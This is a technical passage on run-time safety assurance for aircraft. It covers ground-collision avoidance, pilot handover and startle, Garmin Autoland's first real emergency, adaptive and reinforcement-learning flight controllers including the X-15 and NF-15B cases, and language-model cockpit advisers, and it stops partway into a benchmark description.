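Designers add a margin m for errors in the measured height and the terrain map. The switch must therefore act before the height falls below

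h = vt + v²/2a + m

For an aircraft descending at 100 feet per second (6,000 feet per minute), with a one-second delay, a pull-up of 16 feet per second per second (half the acceleration of gravity) and a margin of 100 feet, the switch must act by about 512 feet (100 for the delay, 312 for the pull-up and 100 for the margin). At twice the descent rate, it must act by 1,550 feet (200 + 1,250 + 100), about three times as high, because the pull-up distance grows with the square of the speed.

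Engineers can calculate the whole recoverable region before the flight, but this becomes impractical when the aircraft's state involves many variables. Instead, the onboard computer can repeatedly simulate the recovery from the aircraft's current state during the flight. Hobbs and colleagues point out that such predictions become less accurate further into the future. The simulated recovery also has to end in a state that the aircraft can maintain safely. Unlike a car, which can stop, an aeroplane has to keep moving, so its safe state might be a circle over clear ground.

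The backup does not always have to be simple. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) check the backup during operation instead of verifying it in advance. The software tests each escape plan before relying on it, and if a new plan fails, the aircraft follows the last one that passed. In their simulations, groups of F-16s flown by neural networks avoided collisions even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. The safety guarantee depends on the accuracy of the aircraft model used for the checks.

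### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on US Air Force F-16s in late 2014, is a working example. It is conventional software, and the complex controller it supervises is the human pilot. The computer predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity, and compares that path with a stored terrain map plus a safety buffer. If the path touches the buffer, the system flies the manoeuvre until the aircraft will clear the terrain.

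In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor, in another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The aircraft had been falling at an average of more than 900 feet per second, so even a short delay would have used up much of the remaining height.

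The system must also avoid acting too early, because military pilots often fly low on purpose. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers used the results to choose a window covering the last 1.5 seconds in which recovery is still possible. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so an automatic recovery inside the window should not be a nuisance. At 100 feet per second, the window is only 150 feet deep.

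The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system therefore does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre. In the last case it alerts the pilot that the protection is unavailable. The ranking helped pilots accept the system. One said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off, leaving them with no protection.

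Air Combat Command, the US Air Force's fighter command, reports that flight tests included 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate could still be as high as about one in 560. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* quotes an executive at Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, as saying that it has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s in service. That count doesn't give a success rate, because it leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent.

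The individual saves are more convincing. Two pilots lost consciousness on separate flights near the Nevada test range. The Air Force Safety Center told reporters that both woke during the automatic pull-up and helped with the recovery, but that their own actions would have come too late (Futurism). Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported in September 2026 that the Navy would begin fitting the system to two of its carrier-based aircraft types.

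### The standard for the architecture

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21), a 2021 standard that ASTM International lists as active, covers run-time assurance. ASTM wrote it for uncrewed aircraft but says it may also suit parts of crewed ones. It specifies an input manager that checks the sensor data, a safety monitor, a switch and at least one recovery function. Developers must build each of these to the assurance level that the safety assessment requires. The "complex function" that these components supervise does not have to meet that level, and in the standard's ground-collision example the pilot is the "unassured function".

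The standard also defines where the protection applies. If D_M is the set of situations in which the monitor can detect trouble, and D_R the set in which a recovery function can deal with it, the system covers only the overlap:

D = D_M ∩ D_R

Suppose a monitor works over any terrain on its map, and the pull-up works at any speed above 120 knots. The aircraft then has no protection at 100 knots, or over unmapped terrain at any speed. Designers must calculate the conditions in which both work and ensure that the system operates only in those conditions. They must also add up every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, as in the switching formula.

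Collins Aerospace applied an earlier edition of the standard to its taxiing prototype, treating the learned component as the complex function. The company says in its slides that the component may still contain surprises, but that the architecture keeps them from affecting safety. This is a fair description inside the overlap, but outside it the switch may act too late or not at all.

### When no action is safe

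*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the Simplex architecture to close the gap that testing and verification leave. Simplex can do this only if engineers know a safe action in advance. Ground-collision avoidance is a favourable case, since pulling up is nearly always safe. For an automatic landing system, the usual fallback is a go-around, in which the aircraft climbs away and tries again. An aircraft with no working engines can't climb away, and one short of fuel may not have enough for a second approach.

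In such an emergency every available action carries some risk, so D_R contains no fully safe recovery. Designers could have the switch choose the least risky option, which the ASTM standard suggests as one way to rank several recovery functions, but someone has to estimate the risks beforehand. Engineers can do this well for a foreseeable fault, such as the loss of one engine, but any fixed ranking could be wrong for a combination of faults they never considered. A rule that always sent an aircraft without engines to the nearest runway would have been dangerous on US Airways 1549.

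The backup also needs correct information. Hobbs and colleagues note that a faulty inertial sensor could in principle make Auto GCAS roll upside down and pull towards the ground, so separate checks disable the system when they detect a sensor fault. The switching formula assumes that the monitor has the correct height and descent rate, so the monitor should not get these values from the learned system it checks.

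### How quickly a pilot can take over

Designers who cannot specify a safe automatic action usually rely on the pilot. The switching formula still applies, but t now includes the time the pilot takes to notice the change, understand it and respond.

Startle and surprise can both slow a pilot down. SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety, describes startle as an involuntary physical response to a perceived threat, which comes several seconds before any rational review of what has happened. Surprise is the effort to make sense of events that don't fit one's expectations. A pilot can be surprised without being startled, for instance when the autopilot quietly changes mode.

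Flight Safety Foundation reports that Gillen, who studied startled pilots, cited research in which a strong startle impaired cognition for up to 30 seconds. An aircraft descending at 100 feet per second would lose 3,000 feet in that time, compared with 100 feet if an automatic system responded in one second. On a normal approach at 700 feet per minute, a pilot who receives control at 200 feet has about 17 seconds before reaching the ground.

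Simulator experiments have measured how well pilots respond more often than how long they take to understand the situation. Landman (2017) had 20 pilots recover from an upset in a moving simulator, once expecting it and once not. The pilots had significantly more difficulty following the recovery procedure when the upset surprised them. Because each pilot flew both conditions, differences in skill between pilots can't explain the result. However, the study does not give the time pilots need to understand the situation, which a designer would need to know for the particular handover, for the slowest crews as well as the average.

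Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) designed a simulator experiment to separate startle from surprise, in which pilots did a listening task while flying. They expected startle to interfere with thinking by causing stress, and surprise to use up attention as pilots tried to make sense of events. The distinction is useful to designers because a quieter alarm might reduce startle but would not help a pilot who doesn't know why the software has stopped.

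### The objection to sudden disconnection

Software tends to hand control back to the pilot in difficult conditions, and the pilot may be poorly prepared for them after a long period of monitoring. The autopilot's corrections may also have masked the problem. For example, if ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot can keep the wings level by applying more and more force to the controls until it reaches its limit and disconnects. The pilot then has to take over as the aircraft starts to roll and several alarms go off.

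Geiselman and colleagues objected to sudden autopilot disconnections after studying two 2009 accidents, Air France 447 and a Colgan Air crash near Buffalo, New York. AVweb's *Safety Researchers Suggest Autopilot Redesign* quotes Geiselman comparing such a disconnection to a pilot who throws up his hands and blurts to the co-pilot, "Your plane!" Human pilots normally agree on who has control before either lets go.

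The researchers proposed that the autopilot warn the crew before it disconnects and that the receiving pilot acknowledge taking over. This works if the trouble develops slowly. In the icing example, the software could raise an alert when it had used half of its control force, perhaps minutes before the limit. It works less well when a sensor fails without warning, because the software must keep flying until the pilot acknowledges and may no longer have the data to do so. Earlier warnings also produce more false alarms.

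Reducing function gradually would address the sensor failure better. An autopilot that loses its airspeed readings could stop controlling speed but continue to hold a safe pitch and thrust, which would give the crew time to find out what was wrong. The ASTM standard allows recovery functions to preserve part of the system's capability in this way. But if five functions can each be on or off, there are 32 combinations, and a crew can't train for all of them. Designers would have to limit the reductions to a few steps that pilots can remember.

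Displays could help by showing which information is still reliable. From a message such as "Airspeed unreliable; attitude and altitude valid", a crew would know which instruments to use, whereas a disconnection alarm indicates only that the autopilot has disconnected. Auto GCAS already does a simple version of this when it indicates that the aircraft is too slow for its protection. A learned component would need similar messages about its own limits, but these would depend on the run-time monitor. If the monitor missed the fault, the display would direct the crew to the wrong information.

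Training can also shorten the delay. In a simulator experiment for EASA, airline pilots who had learned a technique for managing startle were better at collecting information after an unexpected event. The benefit may not carry over fully to real emergencies, which are rarer and more frightening than simulated ones.

None of these measures helps if nobody takes over, so a system that requires the pilot to acknowledge a handover must also have a fallback in case the pilot never responds.

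### Garmin Autoland and the Colorado flight

Autoland, made by the US avionics company Garmin, can land certain small aircraft without a pilot. It follows rules that engineers wrote and has no learned component. Once active, it chooses an airport, talks to controllers in a synthetic voice, flies the approach and stops on the runway. According to The Air Current, anyone on board can start it with a button. It can also start by itself, for example after sustained use of Emergency Descent Mode, a Garmin function that begins a descent when cabin pressure is abnormally low.

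On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers rapidly lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet while climbing out of Aspen, Colorado. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the pilots put on their oxygen masks and the Garmin systems engaged automatically when the cabin altitude exceeded its safe limit (AIN, *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*, 2025). Autoland chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed there. Garmin told King Air Magazine that this was the first time the system had handled an actual emergency from start to finish.

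Neither pilot was incapacitated. The operator's chief executive said they had deliberately left the system in control out of "conservative judgment" (AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*). Yet the automated radio calls reported "pilot incapacitation", according to the news aggregator Particle.news (*Garmin Autoland Executes First Real‑World Emergency Landing on King Air in Colorado*). The FAA said only that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control and that the emergency system had activated (quoted in Good Morning America, 2025). Most of the detail comes from the operator, which has an interest in how people judge its crew.

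If these accounts are right, the software announced that the pilots were incapacitated when they were not. The operator says the trigger was cabin pressure, which does not measure the pilots' condition. Low pressure can make a crew unconscious within minutes, but a conscious crew in oxygen masks may also leave an automatic system engaged, so the indications fitted both states.

This uncertainty did little harm to the decision to land, because an early landing was reasonable in either case. The situation was ambiguous for the controllers, who had to decide what help to give without knowing whether a pilot was conscious and could describe the fault or ask for a different runway. A message such as "automatic landing in progress, pilot condition unknown" would have been accurate in both cases. The rules for flying the aircraft seem to have been sound, and the mistake was to broadcast a guess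 as a fact. A learned system that estimated the pilots' condition from cameras or control inputs might be more accurate, but it would still need a way to report that their condition was unknown.

One successful emergency landing is very little evidence that Autoland is reliable. With 95% confidence, it rules out only failure rates above 95%. The case for trusting Autoland rests mainly on its certification and on test landings, where engineers can check its behaviour repeatedly.

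### One pilot instead of two

Airliner manufacturers have proposed flying with fewer pilots. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs), one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. In single-pilot operations (SiPOs), there would be only one pilot for the whole flight. EASA commissioned Dutch and German research centres to study both, and *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) presents some of their conclusions.

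The project found that a level of safety equivalent to today's two-pilot operations "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits (EASA). AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the main risks as incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking between pilots. Its headline goes further than the finding, which concerns current cockpits and the limits of the research. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that EASA wants more research and new technology before it recommends going ahead.

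A rough calculation shows how reliable the automation would have to be. Suppose a lone pilot becomes incapacitated once in a million flight hours (an invented figure), and the aircraft crashes unless an automatic system takes over and lands. To limit such crashes to one in a billion flight hours, the system must fail no more than once in 1,000 activations. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes about 3,000 activations without a failure. Engineers could run that many test landings, but these would not show how reliably the system recognises a pilot who has fallen asleep or become confused.

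An automatic landing system also replaces only part of what a second pilot does. It can land the aircraft after an incapacitation, but it does not detect that an alert pilot has entered the wrong altitude. A handover in the cruise would also take longer while the second pilot is resting, because that pilot has to wake up and return to the controls before learning what has gone wrong. Before the findings came out, Goytia (2025) reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* that EASA had moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030.

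## Flight controllers that adapt to damage and failures

Engineers verify a backup controller against a model of how the aircraft responds to its controls. If a control surface jams or part of a wing breaks off, the model no longer matches the aircraft, and a recovery that worked on the undamaged aircraft may fail. Designers can prepare for this with robust control, adaptive control or reinforcement learning.

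A robust controller never changes, but its designers leave room for the aircraft to differ from the model. Let x be the aircraft's rate of rotation, ẋ the rate at which x changes, and u the controller's command:

ẋ = ax + u

If a is negative, a rotation dies away without help, and if a is positive, it grows. With the fixed rule u = −kx, the equation becomes ẋ = (a − k)x, so the rotation dies away as long as a is less than k. A controller with k = 3 tolerates any damage that leaves a below 3, but loses the aircraft if a rises to 4. Designers can't just make k very large, because real controls respond late, and strong corrections that arrive late cause oscillations. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* gives the example of an aircraft lost in 1984 after its wings changed sweep without the matching transfer of fuel, which changed its stability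 more than its control system could tolerate.

An adaptive controller changes its own settings in flight, either by estimating how the aircraft now behaves or by adjusting the settings directly until the aircraft responds as intended. A reinforcement-learning controller learns in simulation and usually stays fixed afterwards, but it can cope with damage if its training included enough variation.

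### How an adaptive controller corrects itself

In model-reference adaptive control, the software calculates how an ideal aircraft would respond to the pilot's command r and compares this with what the real one does. Let the ideal response be

ẋₘ = −cxₘ + cr

where c is a positive number that sets how quickly the ideal aircraft responds. The controller commands u = cr − θx, where θ is a setting it can change. If θ equals a + c, the real aircraft behaves exactly like the ideal one. Nobody knows a after the damage, so the controller adjusts θ using the error e = x − xₘ:

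θ̇ = γex

Here γ is the learning rate. If the aircraft rotates faster than the ideal one, θ rises and the controller resists the rotation more strongly.

Engineers can prove that this works without ever finding a:

1. Call the right setting θ* = a + c. Subtracting the ideal equation from the real one gives ė = −ce + (θ* − θ)x.
2. Define V = e²/2 + (θ* − θ)²/2γ, which is zero only when both the error and the mistake in the setting are zero.
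3. Differentiate V and substitute the two rules. The terms containing (θ* − θ) cancel, leaving V̇ = −ce².

V can therefore never increase, so the error and the setting both stay bounded. If the pilot's commands are limited in size, the error also shrinks towards zero. The setting may never reach θ*, though. In steady flight with x at zero, θ stays constant and the controller learns nothing until the aircraft manoeuvres.

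The proof also limits the error during adaptation. Suppose damage raises θ* from 0 to 3 while e is zero. V then starts at 9/(2γ), so the error can never exceed 3/√γ, which is 3 degrees per second for γ = 1 and 1 degree per second for γ = 9. Because this limit shrinks as γ grows, faster learning appears to have no drawback.

### What the proof assumes

The cancellation in step 3 depends on θ* staying constant after the damage. If a loose surface keeps moving, V̇ gains an extra term, (θ* − θ)θ̇*/γ, which can be positive, so V can grow. The proof also assumes that u pushes the aircraft in the expected direction. If the damage reverses the effect of a control, each correction makes the error worse. The equations also omit delays, false sensor readings and limits on how far a surface can move.

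Designers can add some of these, one at a time. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, use a version for several motions and surfaces at once:

θ̇ = −Γ ω eᵀ P B sign(Λ)

The list ω contains the aircraft's measured motions and a constant, Γ contains the learning rates, B describes how each control surface moves the aircraft, and P is a table of numbers from the stability proof. Λ is the share of its normal effect that each surface retains. The controller uses the surfaces' travel limits to remove the part of the error caused by reaching them, then learns from the rest. Another term stops the settings from growing too large.

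This guarantee covers control surfaces that lose part of their effect or reach their limits. It requires the sign of Λ to be known, so it does not cover a reversed control, and the equations have no term for a faulty sensor.

### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was an American rocket aircraft that made nearly 200 flights between 1959 and 1968. One of the three built had an adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96. It followed written rules and had no learned component. According to Dydek and colleagues, the MH-96 kept its gains, the strength of its corrections, as high as it could. It measured oscillations near 0.5 hertz in its own output, lowered the gains when the oscillations passed a threshold, and otherwise raised them. Pilots generally rated this aircraft as good as or better than the two with fixed gains, especially during re-entry.

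On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance degraded the controls while Major Michael Adams was climbing. The aircraft drifted off its heading, was 15 degrees to the right of it at the peak altitude of 266,000 feet, and entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet but was then in an upside-down dive. The MH-96 began a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, which prevented further recovery. The aircraft broke up at about 65,000 feet and Adams died.

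The adaptive system clearly contributed to the last stage of the accident, and NASA's short account also attributes the final oscillation to it. Its part in the earlier loss of control is less certain. The accident board blamed a combination of distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo, with the electrical disturbance as a further factor. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) used reconstructed flight data and found that failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments had substantially affected the pilot's decisions. They also found design oversights in the interface between pilot and aircraft. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) wrote in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* that this was still the only aerospace flight accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

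Dydek and colleagues had no recorded data from the crash, so they simulated an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface. The simulated X-15 drifted, dived and spun much as the real one had, but the simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking before the spin or the recovery from the spin. The MH-96 had separate control loops for pitch, roll and yaw, and could only raise or lower the gain of each. A failure on one side of the aircraft mixes those motions, and changing the gains can't undo that.

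The researchers then replaced the MH-96 with their own controller, and the simulated aircraft completed the flight. They conclude that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with modern controllers. That goes well beyond the evidence, because they tested only one failure, and it was exactly the kind their controller was designed for. Nor can any controller correct a pilot's misreading of an instrument. Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* quotes a NASA report that blamed "a stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller". An adaptive system can therefore be stable under its designers' assumptions and still fail when the aircraft no longer meets them.

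### NASA's F-15 flights

From 2006, NASA flew a heavily modified F-15 with a neural network that kept learning in flight, which makes it a learning system in the FAA's terms. A conventional controller calculated the control-surface movements needed for the response the pilot wanted, and the network added a correction. The software updated each weight 80 times a second, in proportion to the current error and that weight's input, much as in θ̇ = γex. It ignored errors inside a dead zone, set at 120% of the errors seen in simulated flight without a failure, so that the network would not keep adapting to a healthy aircraft. The flight-critical computers limited what the network could do.

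The main test simulated a jammed stabilator, a movable tail surface. The F-15 has one on each side, and moves them in the same direction to pitch and in opposite directions to roll. With one jammed, pulling the stick back produces half the expected pitch and also rolls the aircraft. NASA simulated the jam by commanding the left stabilator to stay at its normal trimmed position, or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. Two pilots then flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable).

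*Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, reports that with the stabilator jammed at its trimmed position, the average pilot rating worsened from 4 without the adaptive network to 5 with it. The pitch response generally improved, but one pilot rated the roll control 7 in two of the three jams. He had encountered a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses fall out of step and amplify each other.

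The baseline also shifted during the tests. In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) report that, without the network, the other pilot rated the jammed aircraft 5 on his first attempt and 3 on a later date. He had learned to move the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes suggest that these diagonal inputs may have affected what the network learned.

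A stability proof had guaranteed that the tracking error and the network's weights would stay within bounds, but an oscillation within those bounds can still make the aircraft unpleasant or dangerous to fly. Burken and colleagues traced the problem to one of the network's inputs, which came from the conventional error correction and was therefore closely related to the error that drove the learning. That input's weight tended to grow in one direction. Delays of four or five computing cycles (about 50 to 60 milliseconds) created further errors, which made the weight grow faster and strengthened the oscillation.

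The team removed that input, used one smaller dead zone for each axis, slowed learning during aggressive manoeuvres and made unused weights decay. The average formation rating improved to 3. In a separate exercise of banking from side to side, the largest roll-rate error was about 14 degrees per second without a network, at least as large with the first network, and 7 with the redesigned one. Burken and colleagues say that a definitive rating would need more data. The engineers had also seen how the first network handled this failure before they designed the second, so the result is good evidence that they fixed a known problem but much weaker evidence that the redesign would cope with unfamiliar damage.

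The first network did better when NASA made the aircraft less stable in pitch by changing how its canards, two small wings near the nose, moved with the angle of attack. In the most severe case flown both with and without adaptation, Bosworth's stability margins imply that the aircraft would become unstable if its pitch corrections weakened by about 44% with adaptation, or about 18% without it.

### Controllers trained on failures

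With reinforcement learning, a controller can learn in a simulator instead of adjusting during flight. *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control* (Dally and van Kampen, 2022) takes this approach, partly because learning in flight had been unreliable. In one earlier simulation, agents that learned while flying failed in 24% of runs. Dally and van Kampen's controller learned to fly a detailed simulation of a Cessna Citation 500 business jet. One network tracked altitude and passed a target pitch angle to another, which moved the elevator, ailerons and rudder 100 times a second.

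The controller's average error on a climbing turn at 40 degrees of bank was 2.64% on a normalised scale. The simulated jet also completed the turn in six failure cases, including a rudder jammed at 15 degrees, ailerons with 70% less effect, icing and a centre of gravity shifted backwards. Dally and van Kampen call such failures unexpected. The controller did not adapt to them, so its success came from robustness acquired in training.

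Marquis and Farhood (2026), in *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, separate the training failures from the test failures more clearly. They simulated a small drone following a curved path in wind and gusts. In training, either aileron or the rudder could stick at its centre, or at 25% or 50% of its travel in either direction. The tests added angles in between, such as 37.5%, and a new type of failure in which the surface moved erratically for 1 to 10 seconds, holding each position for a second or less.

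The researchers compared three networks, all of which received a description of the current fault. The plain one took it as six extra inputs. In the other two, a second network used the description to adjust the main one. The method called FiLM changes each hidden layer from φ(Wx + b) to

φ(s(Wx + b) + t)

where the second network supplies a scale s and a shift t for each neuron. The other method, LoRA, makes a restricted set of changes to the weights W themselves. The table gives distances from the intended path in metres, over 1,000 simulated flights for each kind of failure.

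| Network | Failed surface | Stuck: average | Stuck: worst | Moving: average | Moving: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Right aileron | 3.6 | 20.7 | 4.3 | 32.2 |
| Plain | Left aileron | 3.7 | 19.9 | 5.4 | 34.3 |
| Plain | Rudder | 4.3 | 36.8 | 30.5 | 159.9 |
| FiLM | Right aileron | 1.7 | 18.9 | 4.2 | 20.3 |
| FiLM | Left aileron | 1.8 | 18.8 | 3.9 | 24.0 |
| FiLM | Rudder | 2.6 | 21.3 | 7.7 | 26.7 |
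| LoRA | Right aileron | 2.2 | 18.8 | 2.4 | 20.1 |
| LoRA | Left aileron | 2.1 | 20.0 | 3.0 | 19.7 |
| LoRA | Rudder | 3.5 | 21.6 | 7.5 | 29.9 |

The plain network looked adequate on stuck surfaces but did worse on the unfamiliar failure, a moving rudder. Its average error was seven times its error with a stuck rudder, while the errors of the other two roughly doubled or tripled. A developer who tested only the failures from training would have missed most of this difference.

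The failures with moving surfaces were only partly new, however, because the same three surfaces failed, one at a time, mostly at angles within the trained range. No test involved the elevator, two simultaneous failures or a damaged wing. The software also gave each network the identity and current position of the failed surface throughout. On a real aircraft, a position sensor could supply this information for a jammed rudder, but it might report normal movement if half the rudder had broken off.

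Small design choices also mattered a great deal. LoRA's rank setting controls how much the second network can change the first. At ranks of 32 and 64, the peak error with a moving rudder averaged 20 to 22 metres, but at 48 it exceeded 150 metres. Marquis and Farhood compared the designs on the moving failures and put the best version of each in the main table. If they used those results to choose the versions, the failures influenced the selection even though they were absent from training.

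Training can also search for difficult conditions instead of sampling them at random. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) trains a second learner to disturb the aircraft model in ways that make the controller fail. The resulting controller could track its path better, with less control effort, than one trained on random disturbances. The second learner can only use the kinds of disturbance that its designers allow, so they still need to anticipate what might break.

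Both of these drone studies leave flight tests to future work. However, *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) cites a journal paper on flight tests of control laws that kept learning in the air. The aircraft was in the class covered by CS-25, Europe's certification standard for large aeroplanes. A flight test on a healthy aircraft would show that such a controller can fly the aircraft, but its response to damage needs a separate test, as was done on the F-15.

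### Reading a controller

The F-15 network was unusually easy to read. Its designers left out the products of inputs that this type of network normally uses, partly to make each input's effect easier to analyse. Each correction was a weighted sum, with 7 weights for pitch, 6 for roll and 10 for yaw. After the flights, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the recorded weights into a model of the aircraft and changed them one at a time. They traced the strange roll response mainly to one weight, which passed roll commands into the pitch correction. Setting it to zero restored the normal roll response but brought back unwanted pitching. Strengthening a weight in the roll network instead fixed the roll with no apparent drawback. The software had not made this change because the errors during the oscillation were inside the dead zone.

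This analysis describes the controller at only one moment. Bosworth found that the weights did not reliably settle, especially after the larger losses of stability. When a pilot repeated a test, moving the stick back and forth at increasing speed, the weights changed again and one reached its limit. The aircraft then followed the ideal response more closely but had less margin against fast oscillations. To calculate the stability margins, Bosworth had to fix the weights at their average values, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. A certifier would need to know that every set of weights the software could reach is safe, and an investigator would need a record of how the weights changed. Storing all 23 weights ten times a second, at four bytes each, would take less than a kilobyte per second.

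Reinforcement-learning controllers with fixed weights avoid this problem but are harder to interpret. The part of Marquis and Farhood's plain network that flies the aircraft has about 7,000 weights. One remedy is to train a network and then fit a simpler model to its behaviour. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama did this with decision trees in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), concentrating on the situations where a wrong choice would hurt performance most. The trees performed as well as the networks at balancing a pole on a cart and at two simple versions of the video game Pong. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Verma, Murali and colleagues searched for short programs to drive a simulated racing car. The programs lapped more slowly than a network but drove more smoothly and transferred better to unfamiliar tracks.

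Flight control is harder for decision trees, because a tree gives one fixed command for each range of inputs. Suppose the right command is −2 times the error, for errors between −5 and 5 degrees. A tree needs 40 branches to stay within a quarter of a degree of that command, even with only one input, and the drone's network has 40 inputs. Short formulas suit smooth control better, but engineers would have to repeat the failure tests on a formula that replaced the network, since it could match the network in normal flight and differ from it after damage.

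### Damage the crew can't feel

A controller that compensates well can hide how little control remains. In the F-15 tests, the software retrimmed the aircraft after each jam, and Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that all three sizes of jam then felt essentially the same in small manoeuvres. The larger jams had left the working surfaces closer to their limits, so a full-stick roll was more likely to use up the remaining travel, but gentle manoeuvres would not have warned the pilot of this.

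Dydek and colleagues' simulated X-15 is a more extreme case. After the damage, its right-hand control surface was only as effective as one that could move 6 degrees each way instead of 30, and the controller was at or near its limits for long periods. The aircraft still followed nearly the same path as an undamaged one, so a crew watching only altitude and heading would have seen an ordinary flight.

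Designers could show the crew how much control remains in each direction. If a surface can move 20 degrees either way and the controller is holding it at 15 to keep the wings level, only 5 degrees are left to counter a gust from one side, but 35 are left for a gust from the other. Pilots could use that information without understanding how the controller works, for instance to avoid steep turns or choose a runway with less crosswind. The display would also need to account for how well the surface still works, because 5 degrees of travel on a broken surface may do almost nothing.

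## Language models in abnormal and emergency situations

A crew that knows how much control remains must still decide how to use it. For most faults, engineers have made that decision in advance and written it as a checklist. They cannot write a checklist for every situation because faults can combine. An aircraft with 100 possible faults has 4,950 possible pairs of faults and 161,700 possible sets of three, and the right response also depends on altitude, weather and fuel. The crew of US Airways 1549 had a checklist for losing both engines, but it was written for a failure at a higher altitude.

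Narrow learned software has the same gap, since a runway network outputs runway corners whatever has gone wrong. A language model can respond to a much broader range of situations. Its developers train a large neural network to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, then train it further to follow instructions. If the text includes flying manuals, accident reports and physics textbooks, the model may give a sensible answer about a combination of faults for which nobody has written a procedure. In *Drones that Think on their Feet*, Ortiz, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) argue that engineers who write a drone's recovery rules by hand can never anticipate enough situations, and that models with broad common sense can handle the ones they miss.

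Many airlines teach crews a method for such decisions called FORDEC, which stands for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check. FOR-DEC AI, the Kairós adviser in EASA's competition, appears to take its name from this method. Whether or not that software contains a language model, such a model could plausibly help with the early steps by listing facts and options in seconds. In tests, however, language models have failed at the last step, checking whether an action worked.

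### Giving a model the flight data and the manuals

A language model on its own has no information about the flight. Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025), in *LeRAAT*, connected one to the X-Plane flight simulator, using a simulated Airbus A320neo. Their system produces advice in four steps:

1. A plug-in monitors the aircraft's warnings. When a serious one appears, or the pilot asks a question, the plug-in sends the flight data and all warning messages to a server.
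2. The server looks up nearby airports, with their runways and weather.
3. It then searches the aircraft's manuals. The developers had split these into short, overlapping passages and used an embedding model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. The server converts the current situation in the same way and selects the ten closest passages.
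4. The server combines all this into one prompt, the text that a language model receives as input, and sends it to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The answer appears in a window in the cockpit, and the pilot can ask further questions.

The manual search is there because language models sometimes produce false statements that look just like true ones. If the correct procedure is in the prompt, the model needs to rely less on what it learned in training.

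A search works best when a suitable passage exists. On US Airways 1549, a search for "both engines failed" would probably have returned only the checklist written for high altitude. On Air France 447, the flight computers displayed no message about the conflicting airspeeds, so a search would have lacked a direct description of the fault.

Three professional pilots tried the system in two scenarios. In one, the fuel in the two wings became unbalanced at 32,000 feet between Miami and San Francisco. The software identified a possible leak and ranked airports by runway length, weather and distance. In the other, two hydraulic pumps failed on final approach to Seattle in poor weather. The software advised landing because more systems might fail if the flight continued.

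All three pilots valued the comparison of airports. Those who followed the advice resolved the situation faster than those who did not, but a comparison among three pilots is very weak evidence. Schlichting and colleagues also did not report how often the advice was correct.

### AeroCopilotBench

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu et al., 2026) measured correctness on a much larger scale. It uses a simulated cockpit in which a language model acts as the pilot monitoring, the crew member who reads the instruments and works the switches while the other pilot flies. The tasks come from the handbooks of two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44-180, and cover 12 kinds of emergency, including engine failures, fires, electrical faults and undercarriage that will not extend. The researchers made 73 tasks by varying details such as which engine had failed.

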